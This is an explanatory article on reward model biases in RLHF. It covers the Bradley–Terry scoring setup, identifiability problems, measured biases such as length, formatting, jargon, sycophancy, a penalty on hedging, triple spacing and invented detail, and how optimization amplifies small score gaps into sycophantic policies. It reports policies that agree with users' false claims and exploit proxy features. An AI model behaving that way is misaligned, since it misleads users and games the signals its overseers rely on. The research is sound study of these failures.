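# Reward model biases such as length preference and sycophancy as simple proxy features chosen during training

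## What is a reward model, and when is its preference a bias?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is meant to be higher for better answers. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system has picked the better of two answers, then use its scores to train a language model. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lets them train for qualities such as helpfulness, for which nobody can write an automatic check.

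Reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that are longer, sound more confident or agree with the user, even when those answers are no better. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that early in training, the model comes to rely on simple features that predict the labels, which leaves little pressure to learn what people value. Other explanations attribute the biases to the labels themselves, or to the language model that the reward model is trained from.

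### From comparisons to a score

Developers start with a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. They usually fine-tune it on example conversations so that it follows instructions. Then they collect preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label for the preferred one. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example where the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The preferred answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more strongly. The rejected answer mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff".

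Labels do not always come from hired raters. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets. The first has 19,600 examples with human labels. The second has 100,000 pairs from a technical question site, where upvotes decided which answer counted as better. The third has 40,000 pairs in which a model wrote both answers, and the prompt for the losing answer could ask for something unhelpful.

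The reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, used the standard design. The network reads the prompt and answer and arrives at a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, at the last token. A linear layer turns that list into one score:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer. The score is a single number with no upper or lower bound. It must reflect accuracy, tone, completeness and layout together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

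Training needs a rule that connects scores to labels, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that item A beats item B at A's share of their combined strength. If the strength is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, the rule becomes

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

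Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, that means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), this pairwise formulation still dominates in practice.

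Suppose a reward model has learned to add 0.005 to an answer's score for each token, and two answers are equally good but one is 100 tokens longer. The extra tokens add 0.5 to the longer answer's score, and $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$, so the model predicts that the longer answer wins about 62% of the time. With 400 extra tokens, the gap is 2 points and the predicted win rate is 88%. Length can also outweigh quality. If the shorter answer's quality earns it 0.3 more points, a 100-token difference still leaves the longer one ahead by 0.2, with a predicted win rate of 55%.

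### From a score to a trained model

The language model that developers train against the score is the policy. It writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Pursued without limit, this would lead the policy to any text with a high score, however odd. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

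$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi$'s probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, applied such a penalty at every token to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

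This objective has a known solution, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. The size of a score gap therefore matters as well as its direction, and two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies.

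Several procedures use the score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic choice, trains a second network to predict the expected score, reinforces answers that score above the prediction, and limits how much any single update can change. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the later appeal of simpler methods that need no second network. One of them, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and measures each answer's score against the group's mean and standard deviation, as the Manning edition explains. Best-of-N draws N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy.

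Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry loss compares two answers to the same prompt, so developers can train the policy directly on the pairs. The policy's implicit reward for an answer is how much more probable it makes that answer than the starting model did. Implicit rewards can go wrong in the same way, and Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work that found overly long answers after both RLHF and DPO.

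### Three reasons why longer answers can score higher

A proxy feature is a property of an answer that correlates with the preference label but is not what makes the answer good. Length, bullet points, technical vocabulary and compliments to the user can all be proxy features. A reward model that gives longer answers higher scores on average is not necessarily biased, because three different situations produce the same pattern.

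Length may correlate with quality. A writer who knows more about a question often has more to write, so a reward model that responded only to content would still score longer answers higher on average.

Raters may also reward length for itself. A rater comparing two long answers in a hurry can mistake length for thoroughness and choose the longer one even when both are equally good. This is label bias, a systematic skew in the labels that an accurate reward model would reproduce. Xing (2026) shows in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that if raters consistently prefer familiar formats or concise answers, Bradley–Terry scores can represent that preference perfectly, as a bonus added to each answer's real value. The bias then doesn't show up as a poor fit, but the scores rank the worse answer first whenever the bonus outweighs the difference in value that raters noticed.

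Finally, the reward model may weight length more than the raters do. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time and the reward model from the earlier example predicts 62%. The raters' preference accounts for 0.2 points of the difference in score, and the model has added another 0.3. The labels can explain the 0.2 points, but the other 0.3 must be explained by training, the starting model or the choice of data.

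In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the last two situations by experiment. They built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one exaggerated feature, such as jargon or list formatting, and had both reward models and people choose between them. The reward models preferred lists about as often as people did, but they favoured exaggerated jargon and vague claims far more often. The human data is limited to 100 pairs per feature with three judgements each, and all four reward models were trained on the same data collection. Even so, the design is right because it measures how far a model's preferences differ from those of the people it should imitate.

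### Holding quality fixed

Length bias is a change in an answer's score caused by its length while its quality stays the same. It can run in either direction, so a reward model that scores long answers lower than short ones of equal quality also has a length bias. Keeping quality the same is difficult because added words often add content. Singhal and colleagues criticize how much RLHF relies on length, but they acknowledge that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize where it reflects greater informativeness.

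Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two, using GPT-4 as the judge instead of a trained reward model. They divided judged quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information, lost to the original more often than it won, so the judge did not favor length alone. This is an easy case, though, because pasted repetition makes an answer visibly worse, and fluent padding is much harder to tell from substance.

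Averages over existing answers cannot settle the question, because answers that differ in one respect tend to differ in others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a dataset in which negative reviews also happen to contain more typos. A reward model that cares about spelling and not at all about sentiment will then appear to favour positive reviews. What one wants is the average treatment effect,

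$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of one answer with and without the attribute, alike in everything else.

Nobody has pairs of answers that differ only in the attribute being tested, so Reber and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer to change that attribute. Rewriting has side effects, such as silently corrected typos. They therefore had each rewrite rewritten again to restore the original attribute, and compared the two rewritten versions, so that both had been through the same clean-up. They tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel should have no effect on the score, but comparing simple averages and using a single rewrite both showed a penalty for it, which grew with the number of typos. With the double rewrite, the estimated effect stayed near zero.

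The method gave much smaller length effects than simple averages did for leading reward models of the time, and the paper suggests that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. That conclusion is probably too strong. The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This assumption looks weakest for length, because a model may add detail when asked to lengthen a text and drop some when asked to shorten it. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double-rewrite protocol with their own instructions and still found a preference for the wordier version. Both results indicate that a raw correlation between length and score is a poor measure of bias.

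### Why comparisons do not determine the reward

Identifiability is the question of whether enough preference pairs would force the reward model to find the true reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a model of how people choose as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its choices would be enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. For language models there are several obstacles to this, and some matter much more than others.

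The mildest case arises because the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. This doesn't harm a policy, which only chooses among answers to the same prompt. But *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that scores are comparable only where training comparisons link them. If every pair in the data stays within one kind of task, the labels contain no information about how scores compare across different kinds.

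Correlated features are a more serious problem. Suppose that in the training data every extra 100 tokens bring one extra correct point. A reward model could give 0.005 per token and nothing for correct points, or 0.5 per correct point and nothing for tokens. Both would predict that an answer 100 tokens longer wins 62% of the time. Their predictions would differ on a padded answer, but the data contain none, so the labels cannot show which model is right. In real data the correlation is weaker, but the labels still don't record why an answer was preferred. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if many preferred answers are detailed or polite, training may raise the weight of detail and politeness everywhere, including on prompts where they are irrelevant.

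Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, observed this in simulated robots, using true rewards they had written themselves. In one task, a robot arm had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached from the front, so the data hardly distinguished "close to the mouth" from "further along in this direction". After training on about 52,000 preferences, the reward model picked the better of two unseen attempts 97.6% of the time. But the policy trained on it learned to push the spoon toward and even behind the person's head. That policy succeeded in 60% of trials, against 99% for a policy trained on the true reward, yet it scored more than twice as high on the learned reward. A robot arm is very different from a chatbot, but the case is useful because the preferences came from the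 true reward, so label bias played no part. High accuracy on held-out pairs did not reveal the problem.

Human raters add a further difficulty, which Xing sets out in a simple model. The log-odds that a rater picks one answer over another are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^{*}$$

where $\Delta^{*}$ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is here the attention the rater pays (not the drift penalty), and $\eta$ is a habit, such as a liking for a certain format. An even split between raters can mean that two answers are equally good. It can also mean that one contains a serious error which few people noticed. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

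Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters favour A over B and A over C only slightly, with log-odds of $\varepsilon$ each, but they easily spot the flaw in C when they see it beside B, so they favour B over C with log-odds of $5\varepsilon$. Fitting one score per answer to these three log-odds gives A about $2.7\varepsilon$, B about $3.3\varepsilon$ and C zero. This ranks B above A, and more labels of the same kind would make the wrong ranking more certain.

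Xing also proves that for any set of rewards, some combination of habits reproduces the observed choices exactly. The proof allows a separate habit for each pair of answers. Real raters are surely more regular than that, but researchers have to add that assumption to the data. Xing also found a trace of the problem in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The votes contained circular patterns, beyond what chance would produce, that no single score per answer can represent.

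Many scoring functions fit ordinary preference pairs about equally well, and some of them rely on length or tone. When a reward model is trained on these pairs alone, the function it learns depends on the network's initial weights and the order in which it learns features. Other evidence can narrow the options, such as pairs built to break the link between length and content, or checks of the facts in an answer.

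## Which biases have been found, and how large are they?

Most published measurements come from open reward models, because anyone can download these and read their scores. The older models include a 2023 model from the chatbot project OpenAssistant, built on a small network called DeBERTa, and four trained on Skywork's 2024 collection of preference pairs. The newer ones, from 2025, are Skywork's V2 series and a model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The developers of these newer models knew about length bias and selected training data to remove it. The 8-billion-parameter V2 model built on Llama 3.1 led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when researchers tested it in early 2026.

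### Length

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length bias by rewriting GPT-4o's answers to 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena twice. The four reward models trained on Skywork's 2024 preference pairs scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time on average, while human raters chose it 33.7% of the time.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of a correct solution affects how often reward models prefer it to an incorrect one. They used GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, because a solution can be short or long and still be right. For each problem, they had a language model write 100 solutions and picked one correct and one incorrect, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then restated the correct solution at two to three times the length, averaging 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution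 with both the short and long versions of the correct one. A reward model without length bias would prefer the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
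| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, but padding the correct solutions was enough to raise its success rate to 84%. The same padding lowered the success rates of all four newer models. AllenAI's model fell 25 points, to only slightly above chance. Fein and colleagues attribute the declines to overcorrection by the curated training data.

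"Longer is better" and "shorter is better" are both proxy features, and they are equally easy to compute. The reversal suggests that the new data changed which rule the models learned but did not get them to judge the content alone.

However, the penalty may be mostly limited to padded maths answers. On the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, every model tended to give longer answers higher scores. The correlation was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer four. Those figures pool answers to different prompts, so they partly reflect which questions call for long answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the newer models' correlations ranged from −0.06 to +0.13 on general instructions and stayed within 0.03 of zero on maths problems. DeBERTa's were +0.17 and +0.30, respectively.

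The newer models respond little to length when answers haven't been deliberately padded, but they penalize a 171-word solution when it is padded to 477 words. Part of that penalty could be deserved if the padding introduced mistakes or made the solution tedious, though tedium is a poor reason to rank a wrong answer first.

### Lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the same rewriting to four other features. For list formatting and jargon, they again used questions from Chatbot Arena. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about language-processing research, where covering many topics shallowly is clearly worse than giving a specific answer. Three of the researchers served as expert raters for these questions. For sycophancy, they generated 100 prompts that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The exaggerated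 answer validated the user's view and mirrored the user's wording.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models scored the exaggerated version higher in a little over 60% of pairs (skew), and their choice differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs (miscalibration).

The models' skew was highest for lists, where they chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the models and people disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The models showed almost no skew on jargon, choosing the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, but people chose it only 20.9% of the time, and the two disagreed on more than half of pairs. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49%, so the models' scores were no better than chance at predicting which version people preferred. The models chose the vague version about 61% of the time and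 again disagreed with people on more than half of pairs.

For sycophancy, the reward models and the raters both chose the agreeable version about half the time, though their choices differed on 40.6% of pairs. This test found no excess preference for flattery in reward models, but general-purpose language models acting as judges did show one, picking the agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. Agreeable wording is also a mild form of sycophancy. When Fein and colleagues had the user suggest a wrong answer, all five of their reward models often scored agreement with it above a correct answer that they ranked first without the suggestion.

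Miscalibration overstates bias somewhat because human votes are noisy. After dropping ties and three-way splits, Bharadwaj and colleagues found 86% agreement among raters on vagueness but only 72% on length. Even an ideal reward model would sometimes differ from the majority of three raters.

The newer models are less easily swayed by formatting, though not immune. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests this by varying the style of correct and incorrect answers. In its easy setting the correct answer is the more detailed and heavily formatted one, and in its hard setting the incorrect answer is. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) gives results for both generations:

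| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 2024, Gemma 2 27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The 2024 model did worse than chance when style favoured the wrong answer. The best of these V2 models still loses about 10 points between easy and hard, and the smallest loses 35. Here the newer models lean toward the more elaborate answer, although they did the opposite with padded maths solutions. A reward model's length and style preferences can evidently vary with the kind of question.

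Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) also found that bias depends on the question in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. They tested seven formatting features on the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model. Over a broad mix of 512 prompts, only bold text raised the score. On 64 requests for how-to guides, lists also raised it strongly. This preference may be reasonable, since a list suits a how-to guide, but an average over all prompts would have hidden it.

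### What the training labels favoured

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to see where the preferences came from. When only one answer in a pair was a list, the list was labelled as the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the answer with jargon was labelled as better 54.4% of the time.

Training may not have exaggerated the preference for lists, even though it is 65.5% in the labels and 89.5% in the models. The models' skew records only which answer scored higher, and a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. If a model had learned the 65.5% preference exactly, it would add 0.64 points to a list's score. It would then choose the list in every pair of otherwise equal answers, even though individual raters would do so only about two thirds of the time.

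Jargon is better evidence of a proxy feature. Knowledgeable answers tend to use technical terms, which may be why jargon had a slight advantage in the training pairs. People usually rejected rewrites that added jargon without changing the content, but the reward models favored them nearly half the time, as expected if jargon raised their scores because it usually accompanies expertise. The comparison is imperfect because the raters in the experiment did not produce the Skywork labels and may have had different preferences.

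The models' preference for length is harder to explain from the training labels. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length had about the same correlation with those labels as with the choices of their own raters, who mostly rejected the longer version. On these figures, the labels do little to explain the preference, so something else must have contributed, such as the language model that training started from, or a relationship between length and other features that a single correlation doesn't capture.

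Across all five features, the mean correlation between a feature and human preference in the rewritten pairs was −0.12, while the mean correlation with a strong reward model's choices was +0.36. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's. The change of sign is more informative than the ratio, because it shows that, on average, the model favoured features that people slightly disfavoured.

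*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models overgeneralized easy signals such as length and compliance with the request. The models tended to memorize training pairs that broke the pattern, such as those where the less compliant answer had won, but still rewarded the same signals on unfamiliar pairs. A reward model can therefore reach a low training loss and keep a preference that many of its training pairs contradict.

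### Expressions of doubt

Honest answers sometimes include doubt, and reward models tend to score them lower for it. Fein and colleagues tested this by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before answers to questions from four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They argue that a good reward model should rank the four possible answers in this order:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

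It is a problem if a reward model scores an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one. When both answers are correct, favoring the unhedged one may be reasonable, because the expressed doubt doesn't help the reader.

Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The loss was between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the newer models and 9.4 points for DeBERTa, which had less accuracy to lose because it was already close to chance. The Llama-based Skywork-V2 model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one on only 26.5% of the maths questions. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged version higher less than 1% of the time.

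The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model got the question right. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the same Skywork model preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one for 99.7% of the questions it got right. For those it got wrong, where doubt would have been appropriate, the figure was still 98.6%. The one clear exception was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options, where it usually preferred wrong answers that expressed doubt.

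In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and checked which label the reward model scored highest. Ideally, it would give the top score to high confidence on questions it could answer correctly and to low confidence on the others. The correlation between the top-scoring label and the model's correctness was at most 0.35, and it was zero for DeBERTa.

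Neither test included human raters, and people may well prefer confident answers too. The results therefore show that the bias is large, but not whether it comes from the preference labels or from an error added in training. Its size is still worrying, because training on such scores rewards a policy for dropping caveats even when it is likely to be wrong.

### Position and familiar wording

Fein and colleagues found that the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question affected reward models' scores. This bias concerns the order of options within a question, because a reward model scores one answer at a time and so cannot favour whichever of two answers it sees first. They placed the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn and measured how much accuracy varied. On maths questions, the standard deviation across positions was 27.7 percentage points for DeBERTa and between 7.6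 and 17.2 for the newer models. On MMLU, it was 15.0 for DeBERTa and at most 5.3 for the newer models.

The position effect also appeared when the options were listed in an ordinary sentence, separated by commas. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, while the newer models generally did better when it came first. For the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model, the gap between first and last was 24.3 points on maths questions but zero on BigBench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks. Few developers train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so these inputs are unusual for the models. But an option's position has nothing to do with whether it is correct, so any systematic effect of position is an error.

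Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. For each of ten language models $m$, they computed how probable it found an answer, using the log-probability per byte, $s_m$. Common phrases are probable under every model, so they subtracted the median for the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

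A high value means the answer is more typical of model $m$ than of the other models. The study then correlated this value with the reward for 4,800 answers to real user prompts.

The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, but correlations were stronger for some individual language models. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The Llama-based Skywork-V2 model gave lower scores to text typical of two older Llama 2 chat models, with correlations of −0.18 and −0.21, whereas DeBERTa gave such text higher scores.

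This is the weakest evidence of bias in the study, because the test did not control for answer quality. The answers most typical of Qwen2.5 may simply be better, and those typical of Llama 2 may be worse. Reward models differed in how they scored answers typical of Llama 2, which suggests that quality is not the whole explanation, but the test cannot show how much of each correlation is due to bias.

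### Biases that nobody had thought to test

In all of these tests, researchers chose which feature to test because they already suspected it. Wang and colleagues automated this step. They wrote 20 topics, such as debugging Python code and asking for the assistant's political opinions, and had a language model generate prompts for each. Several open language models answered the prompts, and the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model scored the answers. Another language model read the ranked answers and proposed features that the high-scoring ones seemed to share.

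The researchers tested each proposed feature by having an editing model add it to existing answers while changing as little else as possible. They recorded the average change in reward and how often Claude Sonnet 4.5, their substitute for human judgement, preferred the edited answer. They kept the features that raised the reward most and that Claude preferred least, had a language model write variations on them, and repeated the cycle. A feature counted as a bias only if the reward model favoured it and Claude did not. The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. Ten held up on unseen prompts with three different editing models.

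The strangest bias was toward triple spaces between words. On political questions, tripling the spaces raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the editing model, but the judge preferred the result only 2% of the time. The search found this almost by accident, after a typo in one sampled answer led to proposals about spelling mistakes, then doubled words, then extra spaces. The reward model penalized misspellings and doubled words.

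Wang and colleagues then tried triple spacing on all 20 topics, which clearly raised scores on 11 and clearly lowered them on seven. The average effect was +2.4 points when users wanted a conspiracy theory confirmed and −3.7 points when they wanted help with a work email. Label bias is an unlikely cause, because few raters can have preferred triple spaces. The model also didn't learn one simple rule that spaces are good, because the effect changes sign with the topic. The effect may be a quirk of how the network handles text unlike anything in its training data.

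Invented detail is a more practical concern. In the search, a made-up quotation from a named official raised the score by 1.1 to 1.3 points on questions about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then added specific false details that were not obviously wrong. This raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 92% under the Bradley–Terry rule, but the judge preferred the fabricated version only 16% of the time.

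Reward models score on different scales, however. Fein and colleagues found that the average gap between chosen and rejected answers on RewardBench 2 ranged from under 4 points to about 20 across three Skywork-V2 models. A bonus of one or two points is therefore a much larger advantage in some of these models than in others.

Some of the ten confirmed biases are debatable. In several examples, the original answer is a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the edit adds a sentence, such as a suggestion that a distressed user speak to a mental health professional. The judge rated this as worse, but some people would not. For most features, Wang and colleagues also compared the edited answer with the original instead of using a double rewrite, so side effects of editing could have shifted the scores. Neither objection much weakens the results for triple spacing and false details,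 where the edited answer is plainly worse.

### The measurements side by side

In this table, "newer models" means the 2025 models from Skywork and AllenAI. The sizes come from different tests, so they show how serious each bias is in its own setting but can't be used to rank the biases.

| Bias | Test | Size | Do newer models show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Padded against shorter rewrite (Bharadwaj and colleagues); long correct against wrong maths answer (Fein and colleagues) | Older models chose padding 60% of the time, people 34%; DeBERTa gained 34 points | Yes, but reversed on maths: a loss of 8 to 25 points |
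| Lists and formatting | List against prose (Bharadwaj and colleagues); style against correctness (*Patterning in Practice*) | 90% chose lists, close to people's rate; 47-point drop from easy to hard for a 2024 model | Yes, usually weaker: drops of 10 to 35 points in the models listed above |
| Jargon | Technical against plain rewrite (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | 48%, against 21% for people | Not tested in the same way |
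| Vagueness | Broad against specific rewrite (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | About 61%; disagreed with people on over half of pairs | Not tested in the same way |
| Sycophancy | Agreeable against neutral rewrite (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Close to people's rate of about 50% | Yes, when the user suggests a wrong answer |
| Penalty on doubt | Hedged correct against plain wrong answer (Fein and colleagues) | 22.6-point average loss of accuracy | Yes, 23 to 31 points |
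| Position | Correct option moved from A to D (Fein and colleagues) | Standard deviation of up to 28 points | Yes, 1 to 17 points |
| Model style | Correlation of reward with typical wording (Fein and colleagues) | About 0.1 on average, up to 0.37 | Yes, though quality may explain part of it |
| Triple spacing | Spaces added to the same text (Wang and colleagues) | +1.0 to +1.3 points on political questions | Yes, in the one model tested; the sign depends on topic |
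| Invented detail | False specifics added to an answer (Wang and colleagues) | +2.5 points | Yes, in the one model tested |

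## What happens to a small bias when a model is trained against it?

A reward model that scores agreement a fraction of a point higher than disagreement can produce a policy that agrees with the user almost every time. Training keeps shifting probability toward the higher-scoring answers until the penalty for drifting from the starting model stops it, so a weaker penalty allows a larger shift.

### The tilted policy

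The formula for the best policy, given earlier without proof, follows from a short calculation. Let $t = 1/\beta$ be the tilt, so that a weak drift penalty means a strong tilt. Define the tilted policy as

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\,r(x,y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{t\,r(x,y)}\big]$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r = \frac{1}{t}\big(\log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \log Z\big)$. Putting this into the training objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$, the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel:

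$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tfrac{1}{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{t}\log Z - \tfrac{1}{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi_t$ is the one best policy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this policy to work out when a behaviour becomes more common. Let $g$ be 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that does not. Its rate under the tilted policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g\,e^{tr}]/Z$. Subtracting the starting rate leaves

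$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{t\,r}\big)$$

Since $Z$ is positive, the behaviour increases exactly when its covariance with the exponentiated reward is positive. This covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers to the prompt. So if the starting model seldom writes padded answers, a bias found by padding answers artificially can have little effect in training.

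### How much a gap grows

For a behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, the result is easier to read in odds:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Here $p$ is the behaviour's rate before training, $p_t$ is its rate after training, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{tr}$ over answers with and without the behaviour. If the two groups' score distributions differ only by a constant gap $\delta$, the ratio $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{t\delta}$.

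Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time (odds of 0.43), and agreement raises the score by 1 point. A tilt of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, so the policy agrees 54% of the time. A tilt of 2 multiplies the original odds by 7.4, raising the rate to 76%. The table also covers a smaller score gap and stronger tilts.

| Tilt $t$ | Penalty $\beta$ | Agreement, gap of 0.2 | Agreement, gap of 1 |
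|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | – | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 34% | 54% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 39% | 76% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 54% | 98% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 98% | over 99.9% |

A reward model would learn a gap of 0.2 from raters who pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. This reward model represents the raters' preference accurately, yet at a tilt of 25 the best policy agrees 98% of the time, because the policy is optimized to maximize a score rather than to match the raters' 55%. A strongly sycophantic policy is therefore poor evidence that its reward model exaggerated the raters' preference, since strong optimization of a mild, accurately learned preference produces the same result.

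Tilts of this size are realistic. Singhal and colleagues used a penalty of 0.04 in their main experiments, and Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02, a tilt of 50. Real runs stop after a limited number of steps and may not reach the optimum, so the table shows the direction of the change more reliably than its final size. Lamparth and colleagues also note that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by it. The Skywork-V2 models score on very different scales, so they would exert very different pressure under the same penalty.

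The effect also depends on the starting rate. If a model never agrees with false claims, multiplication leaves that rate at zero, and Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model is confident in its knowledge. But a rare behaviour can still become several times more common. With a gap of 1 and a tilt of 2, an agreement rate of 2% rises to 13%.

### When stronger optimization reverses the effect

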